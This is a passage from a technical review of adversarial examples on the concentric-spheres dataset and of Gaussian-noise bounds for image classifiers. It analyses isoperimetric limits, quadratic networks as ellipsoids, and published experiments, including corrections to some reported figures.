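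Some networks appeared slightly better than the limit, which is impossible if both numbers are exact. Several errors of measurement could lift a point above the curve:

- PGD can miss the nearest error, and then the measured distance is too large.
- An average over 100 starting points is uncertain. If the errors form a cap in 500 dimensions, the distances vary by about 0.045 from point to point, so the average has a standard error of about 0.0045. For a network with a 1 percent error rate, that is 4 percent of the limit.
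- The error rate is uncertain when it is small. A network with a true rate of 10⁻⁵ makes about ten errors on a million points, but six or fourteen would be unremarkable, and the limit would shift by 2 or 3 percent.
- The plotted curve is itself slightly low for inaccurate networks, because it leaves out the second term of the full formula.

PGD can only overestimate the distance to the nearest error, so it always pushes points up, whereas the chance errors in this list are equally likely to push them up or down. A network whose nearest errors are closer than the limit can therefore appear to be at the limit. This is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because PGD would have to overestimate the distance by just the right amount for three architectures and a wide range of error rates.

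The quadratic network is a reason to read "close" loosely. Because it squares its sums, it gives the same answer for a point and its opposite. Its errors therefore come in opposite pairs and cannot form the single cap that the limit requires. With a 1 percent error rate in 500 dimensions, two opposite caps give a distance to the nearest error about a quarter below the limit. If a quadratic network with such errors appears on the curve, the measurement must account for part of its position.

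### The networks too accurate for the plot

A network can appear on the plot only if it makes at least one error on the sample of a million points. The networks trained on 10,000 points or more eventually made no errors on that sample, so 36 of the 60 networks appear only at earlier stages of their training. At an error rate of one in a million, the limit is about 0.21, and the plot provides evidence only up to roughly that point.

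The network in the first experiment is beyond that end, but its results still allow a test that Gilmer and colleagues did not make. If a network's true error rate is 3 × 10⁻⁷, the chance of finding no errors in 10 million samples is e⁻³, about 5 percent. The 10 million error-free points on the inner sphere therefore give an upper limit of about 3 × 10⁻⁷ on the error rate there, with 95 percent confidence. The very low average loss does not tighten this limit, because it too comes from a sample without errors. Gilmer and colleagues describe the rate as below one in 10 million, which is a slightly stronger claim than the sample supports.

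At an error rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷ in 500 dimensions, the bound still allows a mean distance of about 0.22:

Φ⁻¹(1 − 3 × 10⁻⁷)/√500 = 4.99/22.4 ≈ 0.22.

The measured mean distance was 0.18, which is below the bound, and PGD can only have overstated it. The gap is about nine times the standard error that a cap would give for 100 starting points, so sampling error does not explain it. If the true error rate is below 3 × 10⁻⁷, the gap is wider because the bound is larger. At a rate of 10⁻⁹, for example, the bound is 0.27.

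The gap looks larger when measured by area. If the errors formed a single cap at a mean distance of 0.18, they would cover nearly 3 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere, and a sample of 10 million points would contain about 280 of them. The network made no errors on a sample of that size. A single cap at the same mean distance would therefore contain at least ninety times as many errors as this network has.

The slice on which the network misclassified the whole outer circle also shows that, at least on the outer sphere, this network's errors do not form a single small cap. The circle contains pairs of opposite points, and a cap smaller than half the sphere cannot contain both points of such a pair.

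Gilmer and colleagues' claim that networks approach the bound has good support for error rates of about one in a million or higher. Only one more accurate ReLU network has enough published numbers to check. Its mean distance to the nearest error is 0.18, while the bound is at least 0.22. That might still count as close, but the true gap is unknown. Gilmer and colleagues also conclude that the only way to significantly increase robustness on this dataset is to reduce test error. This conclusion is weaker for such a network, because rearranging its errors could raise the mean distance by at least a fifth without removing any of them.

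### Building in the symmetry

Several later papers looked for ways to avoid all errors on the spheres. The simplest is to use the task's symmetry. Gal and Smith observe that if a model's answer doesn't change when the input is rotated, one training point from each sphere is enough, because the answer can depend only on the input's length, which is 1 for one class and 1.3 for the other. An ordinary ReLU network has to approximate this symmetry from examples, and the 50 million examples in the first experiment did not remove every error.

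Gal and Smith use the spheres to illustrate a general theorem that an idealised model has no adversarial examples if it shares every symmetry of the data and has low confidence on any input far from the training points and their symmetric copies. The first condition is easy to meet for spheres because their symmetries can be written down, but nobody has a complete list of the symmetries of photographs.

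### Averaging over many classifiers

Bekasov and Murray used a much simpler model than a neural network. They squared each coordinate and fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the squares into a probability for each class. Its decision boundaries are ellipsoids aligned with the coordinate axes. If all 500 weights are equal, the ellipsoid is a sphere, so the model can separate the two spheres perfectly.

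When the model was trained on a large dataset, a search found no errors. When it was trained on only 1,000 points, it made no measurable errors on 100,000 validation points, but the search found points on the spheres that it misclassified with more than 99 percent confidence. Penalising large weights, a standard remedy for overfitting, did not help. Bekasov and Murray explain that the classes are perfectly separable, so a correct model should be confident and therefore have large weights, which the penalty discourages.

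Many different ellipsoids separate the same 1,000 points. A Bayesian method averages the predictions of all of them, weighted by how well each fits the data and a prior assumption about the weights. Where the ellipsoids disagree, the average is uncertain. Bekasov and Murray compared several approximations to this average, using 1,000 models for each ensemble:

| Method | Average confidence in the right answer on validation points | Highest confidence in a wrong answer found by search | The same points, tested on a fresh ensemble |
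|---|---|---|---|
| Single best fit with a penalty | 1.000 | 0.999 | – |
| Bootstrap (models fitted to random resamples of the data) | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.957 |
| Laplace (a normal distribution around the best fit) | 0.501 | 0.499 | – |
| Variational (a normal distribution fitted to the true average) | 0.991 | 0.606 | 0.516 |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo (near-exact sampling) | 0.976 | 0.558 | 0.205 |
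| Markov chain Monte Carlo, with a prior that draws the weights together | 1.000 | 0.341 | 0.301 |

The ensemble from near-exact sampling still misclassified the worst point found, but with a confidence of 0.558, only slightly above chance. A fresh ensemble assigned the wrong class a probability of only 0.205 at such points, so the search had mostly exploited which networks happened to be in one ensemble. The bootstrap did poorly on both the original and fresh ensembles, since its errors carried over almost unchanged. The Laplace method avoided confident errors only because all its predictions were uncertain.

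The prior in the last row centers all the weights on a common value, which the data determine. This is a mild form of the symmetry that Gal and Smith would build in. With this prior, the search no longer found any point where the model gave the wrong class a probability above one half, and confidence on ordinary points returned to 1.000. The errors on the spheres therefore seem avoidable even with 1,000 training points, although the search may have missed some. However, Bekasov and Murray chose this prior because they knew that the correct boundary was a sphere.

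They fitted one classifier of a different kind, and it too made no test errors on the 500-dimensional spheres but was confidently wrong at some points on them. They searched for the worst errors rather than the nearest, so their results do not show how close these models come to the limit on distance to the nearest error.

### Classifying by distances between points

*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (Garg, Sharan and colleagues, 2018) uses the fact that random points in high dimension are at nearly fixed distances from one another. Two points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart, two points on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart, and a point on the inner sphere is about 1.64 from a point on the outer sphere. Linking all pairs closer than about 1.49 joins the inner points into one tightly connected group and leaves the outer points isolated. A new point belongs to the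 inner sphere if it links to the group.

Garg and colleagues extract this structure from the eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the links, and train an ordinary classifier on the result. They prove that in high dimension this classifier is almost always right, even after a shift of up to (1.3 − 1)/8 = 0.0375 in any direction, including off the sphere. The share of points for which this fails shrinks exponentially with d.

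This agrees with the bound on D(E), under which the distance can stay fixed in every dimension only if the error rate shrinks exponentially. The result is proved for large d, and Garg and colleagues ran their experiments on handwritten digits instead of spheres. In 500 dimensions, the distances still vary too much for a sizeable training set. With 1,000 training points on each sphere, more than half of outer points have an inner training point within 1.53, so a perturbation of 0.0375 can bring them close enough to link to the wrong group. In 1,000 dimensions, fewer than 1 percent of outer points have an inner training point that close.

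These distances also cause a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training point, to fail. As Garg and colleagues note, points on the outer sphere are generally closer to inner points than to one another. Even with 25 million training points on each sphere in 500 dimensions, a typical outer point would be about 1.44 from the nearest inner training point and about 1.61 from the nearest outer one, so the classifier would mislabel almost the whole outer sphere.

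### Sampling density and the size of the network

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) give a different diagnosis in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, calling the spheres of the original experiment "under-sampled". They prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier is correct everywhere on the data if every possible input is close enough to a training point of its own class, which means within 0.3 for spheres of radius 1 and 1.3. The 50 million points were too few to meet this condition, but nobody could collect enough. Points within 0.3 of a given one make up so little of a 500-dimensional sphere that covering it would take more than 10²⁶⁰ of them. The condition is also sufficient but not necessary. Bekasov and Murray's model with the symmetric prior succeeded with 1,000 points because it did not have to learn each part of the sphere separately.

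Khoury and Hadfield-Menell focus more on errors near the data manifold than on errors within it. They placed two circles, with radii 1 and 3, in spaces of increasing dimension and trained networks on 1,000 points from each circle. The networks became steadily more vulnerable to adversarial examples as the dimension of the space increased, although the data remained one-dimensional. The theorem about D(E) does not apply to errors off the data manifold, because it covers only errors on the sphere.

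Robustness also depends on how one measures a perturbation. For spheres of radius 1 and 1.3, the best boundary against perturbations measured by straight-line length is the sphere of radius 1.15, which is 0.15 from both classes. If perturbations are measured by the largest change in any single coordinate, the best boundary has a different shape, and in 500 dimensions it comes within a straight-line distance of 0.033 of the inner sphere in places. A classifier that learned this second boundary would make no errors on the spheres and would be as robust as possible under the single-coordinate measure, but much less robust under straight-line length.

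A ReLU network's decision boundary consists of flat pieces, so it can separate the two spheres perfectly only if it has enough pieces to surround the inner one. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell derive a minimum number. Each piece has to fit in the gap between the spheres, so it lies within a ball of radius √(1.3² − 1²), or 0.83, and together the pieces must have at least the surface area of the inner sphere. The minimum in 500 dimensions is roughly 10⁴² pieces. Their published formula gives 10⁷² because it uses a radius of 1.15 to calculate the area, but the argument only supports a radius of 1. If the network must also be correct at every point within 0.1 of either sphere, the minimum rises to more than 10¹⁸¹.

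A perfect ReLU network is still possible despite these numbers, since a single layer of 1,000 units can divide a 500-dimensional space into more than 10³⁰⁰ regions, each with its own flat piece of boundary. But the numbers may explain why such a network is harder to train to perfection than a quadratic one, which produces a curved boundary directly.

### Repairing an imperfect classifier

Głuch and Urbanke try to make a classifier with a low error rate robust without retraining it. They randomly divide the space into cells less than 0.3 across, so that no cell contains points from both spheres. They then give every input in a cell the label that the original classifier gives most often to the data there. This corrects isolated errors, because the points around them are classified correctly. The error rate at most doubles, because a cell gets the wrong label only if the original classifier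 was wrong on at least half of the cell's data.

An input is robust if it lies far enough from the walls of its cell, and in high dimensions most points in a cell are near a wall. The largest perturbation that Głuch and Urbanke's method is guaranteed to withstand therefore shrinks like 1/d, faster than the 1/√d in the bound. They present the method on the spheres as a thought experiment and add that the guarantee may be unsatisfactory when the original error rate is extremely small, as it was for Gilmer and colleagues' network.

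### Later use of the spheres

More recent work uses the spheres mainly as a reference point for theory. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues (2026) trace explanations of adversarial examples based on high-dimensional geometry back to this dataset, and Zhao uses its bound to ask whether such examples result from current training methods or are inherent to high-dimensional space. Neither adds new measurements on the spheres. An independent check of the 60-network comparison would be most useful at error rates below one in a million, where it would need either far larger samples or a network whose error rate can be calculated.

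## A quadratic network whose errors can be calculated

The error rate and the distance to the nearest error remain uncertain for the most accurate ReLU networks on the spheres. The quadratic network, one of the three architectures that Gilmer and colleagues compared with the limit, is easier to examine because a short calculation from its weights gives its decision boundary. The boundary shows whether the network makes any errors, where they are and how rare they are.

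### From the weights to an ellipsoid

The network has one hidden layer of h units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the d input coordinates and squares it. The output layer adds up the squares, multiplies the total by a number w and adds a number b:

output = w‖Wx‖² + b,

where W is the matrix of hidden weights. Training adjusts dh + 2 numbers in all. A positive output means the outer sphere and a negative output the inner one.

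Multiplying by any matrix amounts to a rotation, a stretch along each axis and a second rotation. The second rotation leaves the length of Wx unchanged, so it has no effect on the output. Let z be the input after the first rotation and sᵢ the stretch along axis i. The output is then w Σsᵢ²zᵢ² + b, and it equals zero where

Σαᵢzᵢ² = 1, with αᵢ = −wsᵢ²/b.

This is an ellipsoid centred on the origin, with half-width 1/√αᵢ along axis i. The network makes no errors exactly when the ellipsoid fits between the two spheres. This requires every half-width to be between 1 and 1.3, so every αᵢ must be between 1/1.69 (≈ 0.592) and 1.

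The same result follows from the algebra. On the inner sphere the squares zᵢ² add up to 1, so Σαᵢzᵢ² is a weighted average of the coefficients and can exceed 1 only if at least one coefficient does. If α₁ is above 1, the network misclassifies the two points where axis 1 meets the inner sphere, along with a region around each. On the outer sphere the squares add up to 1.69, so the network makes errors there if any coefficient is below 0.592.

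### The error rate

Write a random point z on the inner sphere as u/‖u‖, where u consists of d independent standard normal numbers uᵢ. The network is wrong when Σαᵢzᵢ² > 1. Multiplying both sides by the squared length of u turns this condition into

X = Σ(αᵢ − 1)uᵢ² > 0.

Each uᵢ² has mean 1 and variance 2. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent terms is approximately normal if no few of them dominate it. X therefore has mean m = Σ(αᵢ − 1) and variance v = 2Σ(αᵢ − 1)², and the error rate is approximately

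1 − Φ(−m/√v).

On the outer sphere, an error occurs when Σ(αᵢ − 0.592)uᵢ² is negative, and the same steps give its probability.

Gilmer and colleagues derive the formula correctly in an appendix, but the version in their main text omits the square root and has Φ(m/σ) instead of Φ(−m/σ). Since m is negative for an accurate network, the main-text version would give such a network an error rate near 100 percent.

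The formula depends on the coefficients only through their sum and the sum of their squares. Coefficients that are too large can therefore offset others that are too small. As Gilmer and colleagues put it, the model adds up incorrect numbers and gets the correct answer for a typical point. More offsetting is possible in higher dimensions, because a random point's length is spread over all d coordinates and the average varies less.

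### Three ellipsoids in 500 dimensions

Suppose α₁ is 2 and the other 499 coefficients are 0.796, the middle of the permitted range. The outer sphere then has no errors. On the inner sphere, the network is wrong when

2z₁² + 0.796(1 − z₁²) > 1,

which means |z₁| > 0.41. The errors are two opposite caps, which together cover about 7 × 10⁻²² of the sphere. A tester would need more than 10²¹ random points to expect a single error.

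Every other point is still fairly close to one of these errors. A point on the equator between the caps is 0.42 from the nearest error. The average point is a little closer to one cap than to the other, and its nearest error is 0.39 away. Two random points, by comparison, are 1.41 apart. A single cap with the same total area would give a mean distance of 0.42, the maximum for any error set of this size (the normal approximation gives 0.43). The mean distance in this example is only about 8 percent below that maximum.

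At a 1 percent error rate, two opposite caps fall about a quarter short. The second cap brings the average point closer by about 0.03 in both cases, which matters less when the caps are farther away.

A more extreme ellipsoid has 250 coefficients of 0.4 and 250 of 1.2. All 500 are outside the permitted range, yet its exact error rate is about 10⁻¹⁷ on the inner sphere and 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ on the outer one. The table compares these two ellipsoids with a perfect sphere, using exact areas except where it gives the normal estimate.

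| Coefficients | Number outside the range | Error rate on the inner sphere | Normal estimate of that rate | Mean distance to the nearest error | Greatest possible mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.796 | 0 | 0 | 10⁻⁵⁶ | no errors | no limit |
| One 2, the rest 0.796 | 1 | 7 × 10⁻²² | 5 × 10⁻⁵³ | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Half 0.4, half 1.2 | 500 | 10⁻¹⁷ | 8 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.26 | 0.37 |

The ellipsoid in the last row falls 30 percent short of the limit. Gilmer and colleagues observe that the errors on the inner sphere form one connected region if two or more coefficients exceed 1, and suggest that this may be why quadratic networks come close to the limit. The errors in the last row also form one connected region, but it extends around the sphere in 250 dimensions, so it is much closer to the average point than a cap of the same area would be.

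The table also shows that the normal estimate is unreliable for very rare errors. In the second row it is too low by a factor of about 10³¹, because one term of the sum stands out. An error there only requires u₁ to reach about 9 while the other numbers are slightly small, which is far more likely than the normal curve implies. In the last row the estimate is tens of thousands of times too high. It gives even a perfect sphere a small error rate, and in 500 dimensions it cannot go below about 10⁻⁵⁶. Gilmer and colleagues warned that the estimate's accuracy in the tail was unclear, although it closely matched the error rates that were large enough to measure.

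They also tried inequalities that guarantee an upper limit on the error rate, but found them too weak to be interesting. But the Chernoff bound, a standard inequality, works well on these examples. For any positive t small enough to keep every factor positive, the error rate on the inner sphere is at most the product of the factors [1 − 2t(αᵢ − 1)] raised to the power −1/2. With the best choice of t, this gives 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ for the second row and 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ for the third. For the perfect sphere, t can be arbitrarily large, and the bound approaches zero as t grows.

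### What training produces

Gilmer and colleagues trained a quadratic network with 1,000 hidden units in 500 dimensions, using new random points at every step. After training, all 500 coefficients were within the permitted range, so the network makes no errors on either sphere. The ReLU network, trained in the same way, still made errors after 50 million points.

Training on a fixed set of one million points gave a different result. The network made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere, but most of its coefficients were wrong. The text of the paper's later version reports 325 wrong coefficients out of 500 and an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, but a figure caption gives 394 and 10⁻¹¹. The text of the first version also has 394 and 10⁻¹¹, so the caption probably describes an older training run. The first version also gives two sizes for the training set, one million points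 in the text and 100,000 in the caption. By either count, well over half the coefficients were wrong, and at either estimated error rate, an error in a sample of 20 million would be very unlikely. Both rates come from the normal approximation, so the true rates may differ from them by many orders of magnitude.

In another experiment, Gilmer and colleagues started training from a perfect network. Every coefficient was within the permitted range, and the network gave the outer class a probability of 0.0016 on the inner sphere and 0.9994 on the outer one. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right class, so it was small but not zero, and training continued to reduce it. The average loss on test points fell, but the loss at the worst point on the spheres rose steeply, and the number of wrong coefficients rose at a similar rate. After 1,000 steps, the network had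 adversarial examples.

Overfitting to repeated examples probably did not cause such an early change. If this run used the same batches of 50 points as the others, 1,000 steps covered at most 50,000 points, a twentieth of the training set. An ellipsoid centred on the origin has d(d + 1)/2 free parameters, or 125,250 in 500 dimensions, so the network had trained on fewer points than the ellipsoid has parameters. The updates probably changed many coefficients to fit chance features of each batch, while the network lowered its average loss by becoming more confident about typical points.

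### Leaving out most of the coordinates

Gilmer and colleagues also studied a model that uses only k of the d coordinates. It adds up their squares and assigns the point to the outer sphere if the total exceeds a threshold. In the ellipsoid's equation, k coefficients have the same positive value and the rest are zero.

In 2,000 dimensions, such a model can ignore 62 percent of the coordinates and have an estimated error rate of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ on each sphere. The squares of the 760 coordinates it uses add up to about 0.38 for a point on the inner sphere and 0.64 for one on the outer sphere. These sums typically vary by only 0.015 and 0.026, respectively, so a threshold of 0.48 separates nearly all points. The misclassified inner points are those with an unusually large share of their length in the coordinates the model uses. The average distance from an inner point to the nearest misclassified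 one is about 0.10, and the upper limit on that average at this error rate is 0.14.

The share of coordinates that a model needs falls as d grows. The first version of the paper gives an example with 3,000 dimensions, where half the coordinates are enough for an estimated error rate of 10⁻¹⁴. According to the formula in the paper's appendix, 38 percent would be enough.

A trained network also ignores some input directions if it has too few hidden units. With h < d units, the output of W can depend on at most h independent directions, so at least d − h coefficients are zero and the network must make errors on the outer sphere. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with 1,000 units in 2,000 dimensions, half the width needed for a perfect solution. Even so, they estimated its error rates at only 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer one.

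*Adversarial Attack Type I* (2018) used this insensitivity to construct errors directly. In its experiment, a quadratic network with 90 units learned to separate spheres of radius 0.8 and 1.0 in 100 dimensions from 64 million random points. Small input changes that altered the network's answer were hard to find. But movement along at least 10 directions had no effect on the output, so a point on the inner sphere could be moved along one of them to the outer sphere, changing its true class but not the network's answer. The resulting point is an ordinary error on the outer sphere, even though it was found by making a large change to the input.

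The width requirement applies only to units that square a single weighted sum. *One Neuron Saved Is One Neuron Earned* (2023) used a quadratic neuron with an additional power term, which can form a spherical boundary by itself. One such neuron perfectly separated points sampled from spheres of radius 1 and 0.7 in every dimension tested.

### Finding the errors without seeing the weights

Anyone who knows the weights can find the worst errors from the axes of the ellipsoid. An attacker who can only submit points and observe the answers has to search for them. Training on the spheres favours no direction, so the attacker cannot guess in advance where the errors are. Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, asked how many queries such an attacker needs in order to do at least half as well as one who knows the classifier completely.

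They proved that attacking a single cap of errors, centered in a random direction and covering 1 percent of a sphere, takes at least on the order of d queries, and that this order is also sufficient. They conjecture that a quadratic network with the same error rate is at least as hard to attack, because its errors can have a more complicated shape. About d² queries should be enough, because an ellipsoid has only about d² free parameters. Being close to an error thus does not make it easy to find through queries alone, although d² is only 250,000 in 500 dimensions.

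Głuch and Urbanke cite 0.18 as the distance at which errors become common for the quadratic network trained on a million points. In the original paper, 0.18 is the figure for the ReLU network.

### Average loss and rare errors

Zack Davis discusses the quadratic network in *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024). He argues that learning the exact shape of a boundary is harder for stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, than "merely being right virtually all of the time." A person would notice well before the millionth example that every point has a length of 1 or 1.3, but Davis describes gradient descent as forcing a fit without ever considering such a hypothesis. A commenter on the essay gives a more precise reason while discussing unlikely inputs in general. Inputs that make up an exponentially small share of the distribution have an exponentially small effect on the loss,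 so a low loss is almost no evidence of how a model treats them.

This argument can be checked on the ellipsoid with one coefficient of 2. The size of b determines how confident the network is. If all coefficients were equal at the perfect start, the two reported probabilities imply a b of about −26.5. With this b, the example network has an average loss of about 0.002, of which its errors contribute less than 10⁻²⁰. Removing the errors would therefore not noticeably change the loss through the misclassified points.

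But correctly classified points also affect the coefficients. Replacing this ellipsoid with a sphere that has the same average coefficient would lower the average loss by about half a percent, almost entirely by lowering the loss on points the network already classifies correctly. Unequal coefficients make the output vary from point to point, which raises the loss on the less confident points more than it lowers the loss on the more confident ones.

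The same holds for every ellipsoid. All rotated copies of a network have the same average loss over the full spheres, and averaging their matrices WᵀW produces a spherical boundary. The loss is a convex function of that matrix, so the average network's loss is no higher than theirs. Minimising the average loss over unlimited data therefore favours a sphere, even though the errors barely affect that loss. This is consistent with the perfect result that Gilmer and colleagues obtained with fresh points at every step.

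On a finite training set, a sphere may not give the lowest loss. A million points provide only about eight for each of the 125,250 free numbers, and chance patterns in the sample can favour some directions over others. More data reduces these patterns, so the quadratic network is some evidence that enough data removes adversarial examples. Davis quotes a similar guess about images that the AI researcher Paul Christiano made in 2018. Christiano expected that classifying every perturbed image correctly would take a larger network, and hence more data, than classifying most of them correctly, but that adversarial training would probably succeed with both. Network size matters too, since no amount of data can make the network with 1,000 units in 2,000 dimensions perfect.

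The amount of data needed also depends on the method. For the distance-based classifier of Garg and colleagues, more data weakens the guarantee. The probability that the guarantee fails grows with the square of the number of training points, because a larger set contains more pairs of points at unusual distances.

Davis's explanation fits the ReLU network better than the quadratic one. In a quadratic network each coefficient affects the output almost everywhere, so ordinary training points constrain the boundary even where there are no training points. A ReLU network can change its boundary in one region and leave it nearly unchanged elsewhere. Ordinary points therefore constrain the boundary much less in the regions that contain errors, and the errors themselves are too rare to appear in the training data.

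## Gaussian noise around a single photograph

Photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere, so the sphere theorem does not apply directly. But adding Gaussian noise to a photograph produces images spread almost evenly over a sphere around it. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses this to extend the argument to real images.

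A correctly classified image x₀ has d pixel values between 0 and 1. Adding an independent normal number with mean zero and standard deviation σ to each value gives a noisy copy of x₀. In high dimension, the length of the added noise is usually close to σ√d, so nearly all noisy copies lie close to a sphere of radius σ√d centred on x₀.

The error rate μ is now the share of noisy copies of this one image that the classifier gets wrong, so every image has its own μ at each noise level. Ford and colleagues assume that noise does not change the correct label, so the error set E contains every point near x₀ that the classifier gives a label other than the true label of x₀.

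Two statements relate μ to distance, and both contain the expression −σΦ⁻¹(μ). One is about the clean image and holds only for linear classifiers, while the other is about the noisy copies and holds for every classifier.

### The clean image, for a linear classifier

A linear classifier's boundary is a plane, so its errors fill a half-space, which is everything on the far side of the plane. Let D be the distance from x₀ to the plane. A noisy copy is an error if the noise moves it more than D towards the plane. The part of the noise that points in any one direction is a single normal number with standard deviation σ, so this happens with probability Φ(−D/σ). Setting this equal to μ and solving for D gives

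D = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative when μ is below one half, so the minus sign makes D positive. The formula is exact in every dimension. Ford and colleagues credit earlier papers by Alhussein Fawzi and co-authors with the same observation.

In the paper's example, a linear classifier gets 1 percent of noisy copies of an image wrong at σ = 0.1. The nearest error is then 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23, from the clean image. In three dimensions, that is farther than a typical noisy copy, which is about 0.17 away. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so its typical noisy copy is 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.54, away. The nearest error is still 0.23 away, about 24 times closer than a typical noisy copy.

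### The noisy copies, for any classifier

The second statement rests on the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Christer Borell published in 1975. Among all sets that contain a given share of a normal distribution, a half-space gains the least when every point within a distance ε is added to it. If the error set has measure μ, then for every ε

share of noisy copies within ε of an error ≥ Φ(ε/σ + Φ⁻¹(μ)).

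Let ε be the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error. The left side is then one half, so the number inside Φ on the right can be at most zero. For μ below one half, this gives

median distance ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ),

with equality when the errors form a half-space. No assumption about the classifier enters the proof. With 1 percent errors at σ = 0.1, at least half of all noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error, and at least 99 percent lie within 0.47.

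The inequality does not limit the distance from the clean image to the nearest error. Suppose a classifier is right about every point within 5.71 of a CIFAR-10 image and wrong about every point beyond. At σ = 0.1, about 1 percent of noisy copies fall outside that ball. The median copy is only about 0.17 from an error, as the theorem requires, but the clean image is 5.71 from the nearest one, about 25 times as far as the linear formula predicts. The clean image can also be much closer to an error than predicted, since a tiny error region 0.001 away would barely change μ.

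If the errors fill a half-space, the median noisy copy is as far from the boundary plane as the clean image is, because noise is equally likely to move a copy towards the plane or away from it. For error sets of other shapes, we can only find the clean image's distance to the nearest error by measuring it.

Ford and colleagues also used the formula to show how rare errors in noise must be for the nearest error to be far away. They report that with noise as strong as σ = 0.6, a distance of more than 5 requires an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵. The formula requires a rate below about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷, since 10⁻¹⁵ allows a distance of only 4.8. In their illustrations, ImageNet photographs changed by less than 5 look almost the same as the originals.

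### The sphere bound in other units

At a 1 percent error rate, the limit on the distance to the nearest error is about 2.33/√d on a sphere of radius 1. The limit grows in proportion to the radius, so it is about 2.33σ on the sphere of noisy copies, whose radius is σ√d.

| | Sphere of radius 1 | Noisy copies of one image |
|---|---|---|
| Typical distance from the centre | 1 | σ√d |
| Error set that keeps the greatest distance | spherical cap | half-space |
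| Limit at a 1% error rate | 2.33/√d | 2.33σ |
| Limit divided by the radius | 2.33/√d | 2.33/√d |

In 3,072 dimensions, the value in the last row is 4.2 percent (0.23 divided by 5.54). The sphere theorem bounds the mean distance to the nearest error, while the Gaussian theorem bounds the median. For a half-space containing 1 percent of the noise, the mean and median differ by less than 0.2 percent.

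The inequality for half-spaces is also a limiting case of the one for caps. As N grows, the first d coordinates of a random point on a sphere of radius √N in N dimensions approach independent standard normal variables, and a cap around one of those d axes becomes a half-space.

### Five networks and the half-space line

Ford and colleagues used these formulas to compare five image classifiers. Three were CIFAR-10 networks, one trained ordinarily, one trained adversarially, and one trained on noisy images. Mądry and colleagues had released the first two. The other two classifiers were versions of Inception v3, a standard network for ImageNet photographs, one trained on clean images and the other on noisy ones. When training on noise, Ford's group drew a new σ between 0 and 0.4 for each image. They had no adversarially trained ImageNet network because nobody had released one that resisted their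 search.

For each clean test image, the first experiment measured the σ at which 1 percent of noisy copies were errors, and the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. If the errors formed a half-space, the nearest error would be 2.33σ away. When the images were sorted into groups of 50, most of the group medians lay close to this value. The theorem would allow any distance from almost zero to more than 50σ here, so this result is an empirical finding about trained networks.

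The adversarially trained network departed from the line the most, and its nearest errors were farther away than the half-space predicts. Part of the gap may come from PGD overestimating the distances. The search also stopped at a distance of 1, so the plot cannot show how images with more distant errors behave.

Errors spread over several directions would have the same effect. Suppose each of the nine wrong classes on CIFAR-10 has its own half-space, the half-spaces lie in perpendicular directions, and they share the 1 percent error rate equally. Each half-space then begins at 3.06σ, so the clean image is about a third farther from an error than the line predicts. A noisy copy can drift towards any of the nine boundaries, so its median distance to the nearest error is only about 1.6σ, about a third below the limit.

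In the second experiment, Ford and colleagues drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, ran PGD for 200 steps from each copy, and took the median distance to an error. They did this with σ fixed at 0.1 and again with σ set so that 1 percent of copies were errors. For all five networks, the median was close to the limit. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training increased the median distance mainly by lowering the error rate in noise, and did little to increase it at a given error rate. As in the comparison on spheres, PGD may have made the networks look closer to the limit than they are.

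Adversarial training and training on noise both raised the average σ that a network could tolerate and the average distance to its nearest error. Training on noise increased the tolerable σ more, and adversarial training increased the distance more.

Networks trained on noisy images still make errors in noise. A CIFAR-10 network trained at σ = 0.15 correctly classified 99.9 percent of noisy training images but only 77.5 percent of noisy test images. For about 40 percent of test images, another CIFAR-10 network, trained and tested at σ = 0.1, misclassified at least one in a thousand noisy copies. By the isoperimetric inequality, at least half of the noisy copies of each of those images lie within a distance of 0.31 of an error.

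### Slices through image space

To see the shape of the error set, Ford and colleagues coloured flat slices of image space by the class the network assigned. Each slice passed through a clean image, an error found with random noise and an error found with PGD. In the two slices shown in the main text, both errors lie in one connected region with a nearly straight edge.

| | CIFAR-10 slice | ImageNet slice |
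|---|---|---|
| Noise level σ | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Noisy copies given the wrong class shown | 0.21% | 0.1% |
| Half-space distance as printed | 0.081 | 0.246 |
| Half-space distance from the printed rate | 0.115 | 0.247 |
| Distance of the error found with PGD | 0.159 | 0.189 |

The ImageNet prediction follows from its error rate, apart from rounding, but the CIFAR-10 prediction does not. A distance of 0.081 at σ = 0.04 corresponds to an error rate of 2.1 percent, so either the reported rate has a misplaced decimal point or the predicted distance is wrong. The error that PGD found is about 1.4 times as far away as the distance predicted for a half-space if the reported rate is right, and about twice as far if the predicted distance is right.

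The ImageNet slice also shows how much the choice of wrong class matters. The photograph is of a panda, and the network labels the error at distance 0.189 as a miniature poodle. A search for any wrong class found a much closer error, at 0.024, which the network labels as an indri (a kind of lemur). If the indri errors also filled a half-space, the network would label about 38 percent of noisy copies as indris at this noise level. If the actual share is not about 38 percent, the half-space model fails for the nearest error to this photograph.

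Other slices in the appendix are less tidy. In one, through a CIFAR-10 image and two random errors, the boundary does not come near the clean image. The network misclassified about 1.7 percent of noisy copies of the same image at σ = 0.05. From that rate, the half-space formula gives a distance of 0.106 to the nearest error, and PGD found an error at 0.12. Ford and colleagues also averaged many random errors, which cancels most of the noise and leaves the direction that the errors share. The average was itself an error, 0.33 from the clean image, while the random errors were typically about 2.8 away. Noise can therefore lead to a fairly close error without any gradients.

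### Noise as a check on defences

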